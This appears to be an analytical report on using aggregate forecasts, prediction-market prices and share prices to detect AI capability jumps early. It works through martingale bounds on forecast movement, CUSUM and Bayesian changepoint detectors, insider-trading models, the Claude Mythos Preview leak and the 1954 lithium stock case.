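# Sudden shifts in aggregate forecasts as early warnings of AI capability jumps

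## Capability jumps, aggregate forecasts and what makes a warning useful

Several kinds of public data track progress in artificial intelligence from day to day. On forecasting websites, people estimate when AI will reach a given milestone, and the site combines their estimates. In prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, so a contract's price can serve as a probability. Leaderboards rank AI models by their results on standard tests, and stock exchanges price the companies that build AI or compete with it. An *aggregate forecast* is one number that combines many people's forecasts or trades, unlike a test score, which combines measurements. All of these numbers sometimes shift abruptly. If such a shift came before news of an unexpected advance in AI, and early enough to act on, governments and companies could use it as a warning.

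### What counts as a jump

A *capability jump* is an advance in what AI systems can do that is well above the earlier trend. It can be a single step, after which progress continues at its old pace from a higher level, or a lasting increase in the pace of progress.

The research group AI Impacts measures a step by how many years early the advance arrived. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives an example in which a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new design now reaches 800. That gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but it took only five, so the step measures 95 years.

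Whether a new model counts as a jump depends on the trend one expected it to follow. AI Impacts finds that the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships made eleven jumps of ten or more years' progress between 1637 and 1876 if one expects linear or exponential growth, but none if one expects hyperbolic growth, which steepens ever faster. Ten years, the smallest jump the group counts, is too coarse a threshold for AI, where companies replace their leading models every few months and a jump of one year is large. Even AlexNet, the image-recognition program whose success in a 2012 competition set off the boom in neural networks, falls short of ten years when compared with the two previous years of results.

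A one-off jump and a faster trend can arrive together. In 1987 a new ceramic raised the record temperature for superconductivity by as much as 140 years of progress at the earlier rate would have. The record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41. Something similar seems to have happened in AI in 2024. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, from the research group Epoch AI, presents an index that combines results on nearly 40 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one estimated score per model. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, with earlier ones. On three of four measures, the reasoning models showed both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast. Those three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics. The fourth, a coding test with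 few attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

The two forms pose different problems for early warning, because a step has a date, usually a model's release, while a change of pace can't be dated until enough later models confirm it. For example, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* places the break in the index in April 2024, using data that run to December 2025.

### How each number comes about

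**Forecasting platforms.** Metaculus is the best-known platform for questions about AI. Its users compete for accuracy scores and tournament prizes. They stake no money and buy no shares, as Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* stresses. The headline number, the Community Prediction, is a weighted median, which is the value with half of the total weight on either side. To give recent forecasts more weight, Metaculus keeps only each person's latest forecast, numbers these forecasts from oldest (1) to newest (*N*), and gives forecast *n* a weight proportional to e^√*n*.

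Under this rule, roughly √*N* people have to enter or update a forecast before the median changes substantially. On a question with 400 forecasters, the newest forecast carries about 2.6% of the total weight, the newest 20 together about 41%, and the newest 26 about half. If one user knows that a powerful model is coming and raises their forecast to 95%, the median barely moves. If 20 users do the same, it rises to about the 85th percentile of the older forecasts, and with 26 it reaches 95%. The rule therefore limits the influence of a lone insider as much as that of a crank.

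The median can also move when nobody has changed their mind. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast that its author has not renewed within 10% of the question's lifetime. In Metaculus' general example of a withdrawal, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%. When the person at 60% withdraws, the Community Prediction falls from 60% to 50%. Shifts on new questions can also go unseen, because the site hides the Community Prediction at first so that users cannot copy it. On many tournament questions it stays hidden for a significant period, according to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*.

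The prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi use real money, while Manifold uses play money and lets its users write the questions. A Polymarket contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Its price comes from an order book, which lists all open offers to buy (bids) and sell (asks). Polymarket's *Prices & Orderbook* explains that the site displays the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest ask. If the best bid is $0.34 and the best ask is $0.40, the site shows $0.37, or 37%, although a buyer would pay $0.40 and a seller would get $0.34. When the gap is wider than $0.10, the site shows the price of the last trade instead.

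This number, too, can change without any news, or even a trade. If the trader behind the 34-cent bid cancels it and the next bid is 32 cents, the display drops to 36%. If the next bid is 28 cents, the gap between bid and ask is too wide, and the display switches to the last trade, however old. These quirks matter most in markets where few people trade, such as those on AI. In Asterisk (2026), a former chief technology officer of Metaculus counted dozens of AI markets on Kalshi and Polymarket with about $25 million in volume, compared with $3.8 billion in markets on wars, epidemics, bank failures and similar risks.

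**Leaderboards and indices** record results, while the platforms and markets record expectations. Some rank models by scores on fixed problems. Arena ranks them by users' votes, and Kalshi uses Arena's ranking to settle its weekly contracts on the best AI. Traders in those contracts are therefore predicting how users will vote, which is different from predicting a capability jump.

**Financial prices.** A share price also comes from bids and asks, but it isn't tied to a stated question. It depends on expected profits, interest rates and how rival firms are doing, so an observer who sees a chipmaker's shares rise sharply has to work out the cause.

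### How knowledge of a new model spreads

Claude Mythos Preview, a language model from Anthropic, is an especially clear example of the usual path because part of it became public by accident. Anthropic gave its staff a first early version on 24 February 2026, according to its *System Card* (2026), the technical report that came with the announcement. By late March, a small group of customers was testing the model. Fortune magazine broke the story on the evening of Thursday 26 March, reporting that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a publicly searchable data store, including a draft post announcing the model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*). A spokesperson then confirmed the model's existence and called it "a step change".

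The official announcement followed on 7 April, with what Anthropic described as a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks. Outsiders had to take most of this on trust because Anthropic strictly limited distribution until it launched a successor for general use. That launch came after what *Behold Mythos!* describes as months of headlines.

| Step | Who knows | Claude Mythos Preview | What could first move here |
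|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Some of the developer's staff | Complete by 26 March 2026 | Market and share prices, if insiders trade |
| Internal tests | More of the staff | From 24 February | The same prices, now on firmer knowledge of how strong the model is |
| Outside testers | Selected customers | Under way by 26 March | Platform medians, if enough of those in the know make forecasts |
| Leak | The public, in outline | 26 March | All forecasts and prices, through ordinary users and investors |
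| Announcement | The public, with the developer's own scores | 7 April | Leaderboards that accept developers' scores |
| Independent measurement | The public, with outside scores | Limited until the later public version | Capability indices and independent leaderboards |

A leaderboard can move earlier than the table suggests if a developer submits a model before release. Otherwise, measurements are the last to move, and only forecasts and prices can move while the model is still secret. For them to move that early, someone who knows about the model has to trade or forecast, or an outsider has to guess well from scattered clues.

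By 15:15 GMT on 27 March, shares in the cybersecurity firms CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler had fallen by between 5.4% and 5.6%, and shares in Tenable by 8.3% (ShareCompare, 2026). Investors evidently feared a model that could find and exploit software flaws, although analysts at the bank Berenberg expected only incremental advances from it.

*Lead time* is the time between a signal and the first public report of the event it concerns. A *signal* is a change larger than the series' usual variation that an observer reads as possible news. The fall in share prices came eleven days before the announcement of 7 April, but about thirteen hours after Fortune's article. The article is the right comparison because by then anyone could read that the model existed and that its maker thought it exceptional. A warning would have had to come before that evening, when staff and a few customers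 were already using the model.

### Counting hits and false alarms

One well-timed signal proves little, because a series that jumps often will eventually jump before something important. Judging a warning system requires counting all its signals and all the events it is meant to predict. The figures below are invented and describe 1,000 weekly checks of a series. A signal counts as a hit if a capability jump becomes public within the following week.

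| | Jump follows | No jump follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| No signal | 10 | 940 | 950 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

*Recall* is the share of events that had a signal beforehand, here 10 of 20, or 50%. *Precision* is the share of signals that were followed by an event, here 10 of 50, or 20%. The other 40 signals are *false alarms*. A stricter threshold for what counts as a signal usually means fewer false alarms but more missed events.

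Accuracy, the share of weeks in which a system is right, is a poor measure of a warning system when most weeks pass without an event. The imaginary system is right in 950 of 1,000 weeks, or 95%. A system that never gives a signal is right in 980 weeks, or 98%, but is worthless because it misses every event.

The scores that forecasting sites publish can mislead in the same way. A common one is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better. On questions that resolved in 2021, the Community Prediction scored 0.108, according to Metaculus. Someone who answered "2%" in every one of the 1,000 weeks above would score about 0.02. That forecaster would also be perfectly calibrated, since jumps do follow in 2% of weeks, but would never have warned anyone. Most Metaculus questions are much harder to predict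 than an event that almost never happens, so comparing the two scores is unfair to Metaculus, and a good average score is not by itself evidence of early warning.

Precision also falls when jumps are rarer. If the number of jumps halves to ten while the system's recall and its rate of false alarms in quiet weeks stay the same, it will catch five jumps and raise about 40 false alarms, so precision will drop from 20% to 11%. Lengthening the window from one week to four raises the chance that a jump follows a random signal from 2% to nearly 8%, so anyone testing a series for warnings should fix the window before looking at the data.

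### Warning or fast summary

A *warning* in the strict sense has a positive lead time, meaning that the forecast moves before the first public report. A forecast that moves within minutes of a news story summarizes what the public has just learned. It can still be valuable. The Metaculus veteran writing in Asterisk first learned of COVID-19 from the site, in February 2020, and cancelled a trip that would have left them stranded. But the outbreak was already public by then, so a health ministry that read the papers would have gained little from the site.

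Public markets will probably produce more summaries than warnings because, as Asterisk argues, a story must already be large before it attracts enough traders to produce a meaningful price. Asterisk concludes that markets offer "useful monitoring of risks, but not detection of them". For example, Kalshi's early COVID contracts drew an average of about $8,000 each. A contract on whether German cases would pass 35,000 in the last week of December 2021 stood at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and cases did pass that level.

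But prediction markets may sometimes run ahead of the news. In June 2025, when President Trump was openly considering a strike on Iran's nuclear programme and many experts dismissed the idea, prediction markets put the chance of strikes that week at 58%. It later emerged that seven American bombers were on their way at the time. The public knew that a strike was possible but not that it had been decided, so the price moved before news of the decision. It could do so because someone had already written a contract on that exact event. Unexpected advances in AI are harder to anticipate this way, since people rarely write contracts on things they do not expect.

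The line between public and secret information is not always sharp. Anthropic's draft post was in a publicly searchable data store before Fortune wrote about it, and two security researchers found it independently. If one of them had sold cybersecurity shares before the article appeared, the trade would have been based on a document anyone with a browser could open, and any price drop it caused would still have warned everyone else.

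## Theory: how much a sound forecast should move, and how to detect an abnormal move

Forecasts and prices change constantly, so anyone looking for abnormal changes must first know how large normal ones are. The only guide to how much a share price normally moves is its own past. A probability is easier to judge because it must end at 0% or 100%, and that alone limits how much a sound forecast can move on average.

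### No predictable drift

Imagine a forecaster who gives AI a 20% chance of reaching some milestone this year, and who already knows that they will say 30% tomorrow. Whatever justifies the higher number, they know it now, so they should say 30% now. A sound forecast allows for everything its author might still learn, which means that the possible rises and falls must balance:

E[π_(t+1) | what is known on day *t*] = π_t

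Here π_t is the forecast on day *t*, and E is the average over everything that could happen next. Mathematicians call a series with this property a *martingale*. *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (2021) gives a general way to construct one that appears in a 1953 book by the mathematician Joseph Doob. Recomputing the expected value of any future quantity whenever information arrives produces a martingale.

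In a market, traders remove predictable price changes by trading on them. If everyone could see that a contract at $0.20 would cost $0.30 tomorrow, they would buy it today until it cost about $0.30. A forecasting platform lacks this pressure. The Metaculus median barely moves until enough people have updated, so it may take days to reflect one piece of news. In the meantime, someone who has read the news can guess the direction of the next change.

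The rule concerns the average outcome, not the most likely one. A forecast of 5% will probably end at 0%, but the rare rises to 100% are large enough to offset the more common small falls.

### A budget for movement

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, use the martingale property to work out how much a forecast should move. They define *movement* as the sum of the squared changes in the forecast, and uncertainty as π(1 − π), where π is the forecast probability. Uncertainty is highest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and zero at 0% and 100%. They show that over any period, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. No uncertainty remains once a question resolves, so a forecast that starts at π₀ has an expected total movement of π₀(1 − π₀).

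Over a single step, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2π_t − 1)(π_t − π_(t+1)). The first factor is already known on day *t*, and the second averages zero for a martingale, so the product averages zero and movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses and a forecast of the probability that both land heads, which starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the forecast drops to 0%, and its movement is 0.25² = 1/16. If the first coin lands heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, so its movement is 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected movement is 3/16, or 0.25 × 0.75.

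If a forecast about AI starts at 0.2 and is sound, its squared changes should add up to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 on average by the time the question resolves. A single jump to 0.5 contributes 0.3² = 0.09, more than half of that. The total for any one path can exceed 0.16, because 0.16 is an average over all possible paths. At 0.5 the question is more uncertain than before, and the remaining squared changes should add up to another 0.25 on average, which brings the expected total for this path to 0.34. Paths with smaller totals offset this one. Suppose the forecast either jumps to 0.5 or drops straight to 0. For its expected change to be zero, it must jump with probability 0.4. The drop contributes 0.2² = 0.04, so the average total is 0.4 × 0.34 + 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.16.

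Because the measure squares each change, one large jump adds more to it than a series of small rises covering the same distance. A single jump from 0.2 to 0.5 adds 0.09, while ten rises of three percentage points add only 0.009 in total.

Random errors with variance σ² in the reported probabilities also add 2σ² to the movement at every step (*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, 2026). If bid-ask spreads typically put the displayed price off by two percentage points, this adds 2 × 0.02² = 0.0008 a day. Over 200 days, the errors alone add 0.16, as much as all the real news should add to a forecast that starts at 0.2.

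Too much movement is therefore evidence of noise or poor judgment, but it takes a lot of movement to be sure. For a forecast that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin show that a rational forecaster has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 5. A more complicated proof lowers this cutoff to about 2.07, and their numerical work suggests that the true value is near 1.31. Even at 1.31, a forecast would have to swing by ten points every day for 131 days before it failed the test. This makes the test far too slow to catch a single jump, but more useful for weeding out series that are too noisy to monitor.

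In data on more than 3,000 forecasters and nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, Augenblick and Rabin found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty could justify. Prices for sports events on the betting exchange Betfair moved about as much as they should once they had removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise. But an average can hide overreaction to some evidence and underreaction to other evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. This makes early warning harder, because the shifts that matter stand out less from those that mean little.

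Many questions about AI ask for a date instead of a probability, and dates have no fixed budget. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however wild, could come from a perfectly rational forecaster, because the possible values might lie very far apart. What does hold is that expected squared movement equals the expected fall in variance. If a forecaster's distribution for some milestone has a standard deviation of ten years, its variance is 100, and moving the expected date forward by five years uses 25 of that. With a standard deviation of four years the variance is only 16, and the same five-year move exceeds the whole budget. An observer who sees only a headline date can't tell these cases apart. (Platforms usually show the median date, for which even this rule holds only roughly.)

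### Why perfect forecasts still give false alarms

The martingale property also limits how often a low forecast can become a high one. Suppose a sound forecast starts at 5%, and let *q* be the probability that it ever reaches 50%. Whenever it does, the event then has at least a 50% chance of happening, so the event's overall chance is at least 0.5*q*. Since that overall chance is 5%, *q* is at most 0.05/0.5 = 10%. About half of the events that sound forecasts put at 50% will not happen.

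Suppose an observer tracks 1,000 separate questions that all start at 5% and raises an alarm whenever one reaches 50%. Fifty of the events will happen, and if the forecasts move only in small steps, each of those 50 must pass through 50% on its way up. About 100 forecasts will then reach 50%, so half the alarms will be false although nobody has made a mistake. Raising the threshold to 80% reduces the false share to one in five, but the alarms will usually come later. Lowering it to 20% increases the false share to four in five.

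Now suppose that 30 of the 50 events come without warning, so their forecasts go from a few percent to 100% on the day and give no lead time. Forecasts for the other 20 still pass through 50%, as do forecasts for about 20 events that never happen. Precision is still 50%, but recall drops from 100% to 40%. Better forecasters could have helped only if there was something to learn before the event. This is the main theoretical limit on warnings of capability jumps, because a jump is by definition a departure from what people expected.

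The same bound applies to contests with one winner. If several companies compete to have the top model at the end of the year, their probabilities add up to 100%, so on average at most two of them will ever reach 50%. *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability* (Aldous, 2013) compares a similar result, the "serious candidates principle", with prices from the 2012 race for the Republican presidential nomination. If four or five companies regularly reach 50% at some point in a contest, the market is probably overreacting.

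### Drift on quiet days

A forecast can change because an event has not happened. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe first, so every day without a gaffe raises his chances a little. By contrast, every quiet day lowers the price of a contract on whether an AI milestone will happen by a deadline.

If the milestone has a constant 0.1% chance of happening each day, the probability that it happens within 365 days is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or 30.6%. After 180 days without it, the probability that it happens in the remaining 185 days is 16.9%. The forecast has nearly halved, though the only news is that the milestone hasn't happened yet. The forecast is still a martingale, because on the first day it has a 99.9% chance of falling by 0.07 points and a 0.1% chance of rising by about 69 points, so the expected change is zero. If the chance is concentrated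 on certain dates, such as a company's annual conference, the forecast should fall in steps, after each date that passes without the milestone.

A median date drifts too. Under the same constant daily chance of 0.10%, the median wait is always 693 days, however long one has already waited, so the median date moves one day later each day. If the median date instead stays the same for a year, a chart would look as if forecasters had not changed their minds, but the median wait has shrunk from 693 days to 328, and the daily chance it implies has more than doubled, from 0.10% to 0.21%.

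A constant daily chance is an extreme assumption. Someone who expects the milestone when a steady trend crosses a certain level would keep the predicted date fixed as long as the trend continued. But any detector has to start from some such assumption, work out how much the forecast would have moved on a day without news, and subtract that from the actual move. If the price of the deadline contract above stays at 30.6% for a day, that counts as a rise of 0.07 points.

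### The cumulative sum rule

The remainder after the subtraction is the day's surprise. Dividing it by the series' usual daily standard deviation gives a number *x_t* that is comparable across series. The standard deviation should come from days when the price was at a similar level, because a contract near 50% normally moves more than one near 3%. The simplest detector raises an alarm when *x_t* exceeds a threshold such as 3. It catches large jumps immediately but misses a price that rises slowly for two weeks, because it treats each day separately.

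The *cumulative sum* rule, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the surprises:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k), with an alarm when S_t exceeds h

Each day the observer takes yesterday's sum, adds the surprise and subtracts an allowance *k*, which pulls the sum down on ordinary days. When the result is negative, the sum restarts at zero, so a quiet period does not offset a suspicious one that follows. To detect a lasting rise of δ in the average of *x_t*, the best choice of *k* is δ/2. With that choice, no other rule with the same rate of false alarms has a shorter delay.

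The university lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) use a simulated series whose average rises by about 0.45 standard deviations from step 11 onward. With *k* = 0.25 and *h* = 5.597, the sum changes as follows.

| Step | Surprise *x_t* | Sum *S_t* | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.13 | 0.00 | |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.16 | |
| 9 | 0.85 | 0.76 | |
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.57 | |
| 11 | 2.09 | 3.40 | The average rises |
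| 12 | 0.99 | 4.14 | |
| 13 | 2.90 | 6.79 | Alarm |

At step 13, for example, the sum is 4.14 + 2.90 − 0.25 = 6.79, which is above the alarm threshold of 5.597. A detector that compared each step separately with a threshold of 3 would have missed the change, since no single surprise reaches 3. The usual estimate of when a change began is the step after the sum was last zero, which here is step 8, three steps too early. The alarm also came quickly by luck, because a rise this small takes about 22 steps to detect on average.

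A higher *h* means fewer false alarms but later detection. The table below shows this trade-off for *k* = 0.5. The times to a false alarm come from Bourazas, and the delays are calculated from David Siegmund's approximation, as reproduced in the slides. Each step is one observation, so with daily observations the times are in days.

| Threshold *h* | Average days to a false alarm | Average days to detect a rise of one standard deviation | Average days to detect a rise of half a standard deviation |
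|---|---|---|---|
| 2.85 | 100 | 6.1 | 16 |
| 3.50 | 200 | 7.4 | 22 |
| 4.39 | 500 | 9.1 | 31 |
| 5.07 | 1,000 | 10.5 | 39 |

Making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection of the larger rise by only about four days. Whether that delay is acceptable depends on how long a new model stays secret. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview for 30 days before Fortune's article. If informed traders had started on the first day and pushed a price up by one standard deviation a day, the strictest rule in the table would have raised an alarm almost three weeks before the article. At half that pace, the alarm would have come more than a week after it.

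CUSUM has no advantage for large, sudden jumps. JMP, a maker of statistics software, compared a CUSUM with *h* = 5 to a three-standard-deviation threshold for single observations. CUSUM takes 10.4 steps on average to detect a lasting rise of one standard deviation, while the simple threshold takes 44. For a rise of four standard deviations, CUSUM takes 2.0 steps and the simple threshold takes 1.2. Bourazas notes that practitioners often run both.

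If a market price is a martingale, a run of rises doesn't make another rise more likely. When CUSUM gives an alarm, the price already reflects whatever caused the run, and the current price is the best estimate of the event's probability. The alarm is still useful to someone who can't read hundreds of prices every morning, but it adds no information to the price itself. But when a platform median lags behind the news, an alarm can also mean that more movement is coming.

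### When the textbook values fail

The values in the table assume that surprises are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). But the price of a thinly traded contract may stay the same for days and then move ten points on one order, and a contract at 5% can rise by 95 points but fall by only five.

Chatterjee and Qiu (2009), in *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits*, tested how much the shape of the data's distribution affects a CUSUM's false alarm rate. They set the CUSUM to give a false alarm every 200 steps and ran it on simulated data with the right mean and variance but a skewed distribution. False alarms came about every 670 steps with one such distribution and every 120 with its mirror image. Having too few false alarms is no better than having too many, because a rule that rarely gives an alarm will also tend to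 miss real changes.

Their remedy is the *bootstrap*, which draws many random samples from the series' own quiet past, runs the rule on them, and sets the threshold according to how often false alarms occur. This brought the average interval between false alarms back to around 200 steps. Chatterjee and Qiu report that it works well with about 100 past observations, but that means more than three months of daily prices without real news, and a new contract on AI has no such record. *Signed Sequential Rank CUSUMs* (2017) offers a method that needs less history because it replaces the observations with their ranks, so one table of thresholds works for every symmetric distribution. But prices of unlikely events are far from symmetric, and an older rank-based rule did badly in Chatterjee and Qiu's two skewed examples, with false alarms every 50 to 55 steps in one and about every 650 in the other.

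Heavy tails, meaning that extreme changes are more common than under the bell curve, are a separate problem. *Robust Adaptive Control Charts* (2019) warns that they increase false signals, and that making a rule robust against them also makes it less sensitive to real changes. This is a serious drawback for detecting capability jumps, because the extreme change that a robust rule gives less weight to may be the one that matters. By contrast, *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) reports that a CUSUM with a target of 30 steps to a false alarm stayed within 0.2 steps of it under symmetric heavy tails. But each step used a sample of five measurements, which dampens extremes, whereas a daily price is a single measurement.

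Even for well-behaved data, someone has to estimate the usual standard deviation. *Nonparametric Cusum Charts for Angular Data* (2017) cites a realistic case in which an estimate from past data led to an error of two orders of magnitude in the time to a false alarm.

Correlation between one day's change and the next distorts the false-alarm rate at least as much as an odd distribution does. In an example by Bourazas, a CUSUM that should give a false alarm every 200 steps gives one every 38 when the correlation is 0.5, and every 743 when it is −0.5. Both signs are plausible here. A Metaculus median that takes several days to reflect one story has positively correlated changes, while a price that bounces between bid and ask has negatively correlated ones. The standard remedy is to fit a model that predicts each value from the one before and run CUSUM on the prediction errors. But a model fitted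 to data with slow climbs will also predict part of a slow climb caused by informed trading, so that part won't show up in the errors.

### A Bayesian alternative

CUSUM gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a change has happened, while the method in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) computes a probability for each possible *run length*, the time since the last change. When a new observation arrives, the method gives more weight to the run lengths under which that observation was more likely. It also moves some of the probability to a run length of zero, meaning that a change has just happened. How much it moves depends on the *hazard rate*, the chance of a change per step, which the user has to choose in advance.

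Adams and MacKay looked for changes in the volatility of daily returns on the Dow Jones share index from July 1972 to June 1975, assuming one change every 250 trading days on average. The prior odds against a change on any given day are then 249 to 1, so the data must be 249 times as likely with a change as without one for the two to be equally probable. They marked three events on the chart: the conviction of two Nixon campaign officials, the start of the OPEC oil embargo and Nixon's resignation. All three were front-page news on the day, so the example concerns how a market reacts to events and isn't evidence that changes in volatility give advance warning.

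The Bayesian method is useful for AI forecasts because it outputs a probability, which an official can weigh against the downsides of acting. But it requires an additional assumption. CUSUM needs a typical size for the change, while the Bayesian method needs a model of the data and a rate at which changes occur. That rate is hard to estimate because there is no long record of capability jumps.

### Watching fifty series at once

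An observer who doesn't know where a jump will show up has to watch many series, and false alarms add up. If each of 50 series has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per day, roughly the rate for the strictest threshold in the table above under ideal conditions, the observer would get 50 × 365 × 0.001 ≈ 18 false alarms a year. With four real jumps a year and a recall of one half, only two alarms would be true, so precision would be about 10%. Watching for abnormal falls as well as rises would double the false alarms to 36.

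One remedy is to wait until two series both give an alarm. If their errors are independent, the chance that two or more of the 50 give a false alarm on the same day is about 0.12%, or 0.4 such days a year. The table is based on the generous assumption that every jump that shows up in any series shows up in at least two in time.

| Rule | False alarms a year | True alarms a year | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
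| Any one series | 18 | 2 | 10% |
| Two series on the same day | 0.4 | 2 | 82% |
| Two series in the same week | 2.5 | 2 | 44% |
| Two series on the same day, plus six days of unrelated shared news | 6.4 | 2 | 24% |

The rise from 10% to 82% depends on the series being independent. New export rules for chips, an interest rate decision or a false rumour about a model can move dozens of AI-related series within an hour, and the last row shows that six such days a year remove most of the gain. Two contracts on the same question at Polymarket and Kalshi are hardly independent either, since traders profit from closing any gap between them, and a Metaculus user who has just looked at Polymarket may copy its price. Agreement is most informative between series with different participants and different sources of noise, such as a platform median and a share price. But those also tend to react at different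 speeds, so the observer needs a longer window, and extending it from one day to one week raises the number of chance agreements from 0.4 to 2.5.

### Why a price might contain a secret

So far, this section has covered how to detect information once it has reached a forecast. That information gives a real warning only if it reaches the forecast before it reaches the public. The classic reason to think it might is that people want to profit from what they know.

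*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) considers an asset whose return depends partly on information that traders can pay for. Those who pay buy the asset when the news is good, which raises the price. The rest try to infer the news from the price, but they succeed only in part because random changes in supply also move it. The market depends on this imperfection. If the price revealed everything, nobody would pay for information. But then the price would contain no information, and a trader could profit by buying some.

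In their worked example, prices reveal more when information is cheaper or more precise. More noise doesn't change how much prices reveal, because it attracts just enough additional informed traders to offset it. An employee of an AI company gets very precise information for free but could be fired or jailed for trading on it, and that risk discourages trading much as a high price for the information would. Some people trade anyway. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) mentions an American enforcement case from April 2026 against a soldier who traded on classified intelligence in a Polymarket contract about Venezuela's president Maduro.

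*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models how fast private information enters a price. One insider knows what an asset is worth. *Noise traders* buy and sell at random, regardless of its value. Market makers see only the sum of all orders and set the price to their best estimate of the value given that sum. Large buy orders push the price up, so an insider who wants to buy holds back and hides among the noise traders. With a single round of trading, the price moves halfway to the true value on average. If the market thinks a share is worth $100 and the insider knows it is worth $120, the average price will be $110. With continuous trading, the information enters the price at a constant rate, and all of it is in the price by the time trading ends.

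A long lead time is therefore possible in theory, but prices alone would not reveal that an insider is trading. In the continuous version of Kyle's model, volatility is constant, and the price is a martingale to everyone except the insider. Even market makers, who see the total of all orders, cannot separate the insider's orders from the noise, so a rule that uses only prices cannot either. The best an outsider can do is treat the new price as a probability.

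In Kyle's model, the insider knows when the information will become public, which is rarely true of an AI release. Caldentey and Stacchetti (2007), in *Insider Trading with Stochastic Valuation*, make the announcement date unpredictable. The insider still reveals the information gradually, and has revealed all of it by a certain time *T* unless the announcement comes first. If the information leaked before *T*, the price would therefore have only partly adjusted to it.

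The number of insiders also matters, and an AI company may have hundreds. In earlier models that Caldentey and Stacchetti review, several insiders with the same information compete to use it first, so the price reflects it almost immediately. If each knows something different, they compete less and the price adjusts more slowly. If insiders are too numerous or too well informed, market makers protect themselves by setting the gap between bid and ask so wide that trading stops. This could easily happen to a contract on the test scores of one company's next model, because many of the company's staff already know the scores.

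For an insider's knowledge to show in prices, some traded contract or share must depend on it, and the insider must be willing to take the risk. Enough uninformed people must be trading for the insider to make money and stay hidden. The secret must also last long enough, and the resulting price change must stand out from the noise. Cybersecurity shares in March 2026 had plenty of uninformed traders, but their link to the secret was weak, because an Anthropic employee who knew what Claude Mythos Preview could do would still have had to guess that investors would see it as a threat to those firms.

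## Historical cases: what stock and bond prices revealed before the public knew

In theory, an insider's trades can move a price long before the secret comes out. This is easiest to check in old cases, where the secret is now public. Economists have found several in which share prices seem to have reflected something the public did not know or could not yet explain.

### Lithium and the hydrogen bomb

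In the early 1950s the economist Armen Alchian worked at RAND, a research institute that advised the US military. He knew that the government was developing a hydrogen bomb, but his colleagues would not tell him which metal it used. He therefore looked up which companies produced the likely candidates (lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium) and followed their share prices. One of them, Lithium Corporation of America, rose far more than the others. Alchian circulated a memo called "The Stock Market Speaks", and two days later RAND told him to withdraw it, which gave anyone who had read it good reason to think he was right.

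The memo is lost, but Alchian later recalled that the shares rose from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, before the test. In *The stock market speaks*, Newhard (2014) collected the actual prices from the Wall Street Journal, and they rose later than Alchian remembered.

| Date | Share price | What the public could know by then |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-September 1953 | $3.50 | A magazine speculated in 1952 that hydrogen bombs might contain lithium |
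| 31 December 1953 | $5.125 | The company reported sharply higher earnings on 30 November |
| 26 February 1954 | $8.875 | On 28 January the Journal called lithium the key to a new hydrogen bomb |
| 12 March 1954 | $11.00 | Newspapers reported an explosion on 1 March, but as an atomic test |
| 23 March 1954 | $13.125 | On 14 March the New York Times reported that it had been a hydrogen bomb |
| 30 December 1954 | $28.75 | Lithium's role was common knowledge |

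The Castle Bravo explosion of 1 March 1954 was the first American test of a hydrogen bomb with solid lithium fuel, and it was two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected. Newhard stresses that the lithium producer's shares rose 461% over the whole of 1954, compared with 61% to 64% for the producers of the other metals and 43% for the Dow Jones index. He takes this as a sign that private knowledge was gradually spreading.

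But lithium's role was public by the end of January, since the Journal's article of 28 January, which Newhard himself lists, named Lithium Corporation as one of three producers. Only price rises before that article can count as a warning. These were the rise from $3.50 to $5.125 in late 1953, which left the shares slightly cheaper than a year before, and whatever part of January's 49% gain came before the article.

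*Explosive returns* (Struby, 2024) tested whether the rise in late 1953 was abnormal. It estimated normal returns from January to July 1953 and added up the weekly deviations from August onward. The total became statistically significant in mid-November, about ten weeks before the Journal's article, and mostly stayed significant until mid-December. But the result is fragile. It weakens if the baseline ends in June instead of July, and if the baseline also includes April to December 1954, the total is mostly insignificant until late March. That last check may be too strict, because the later months probably include some of the bomb's effect on the shares.

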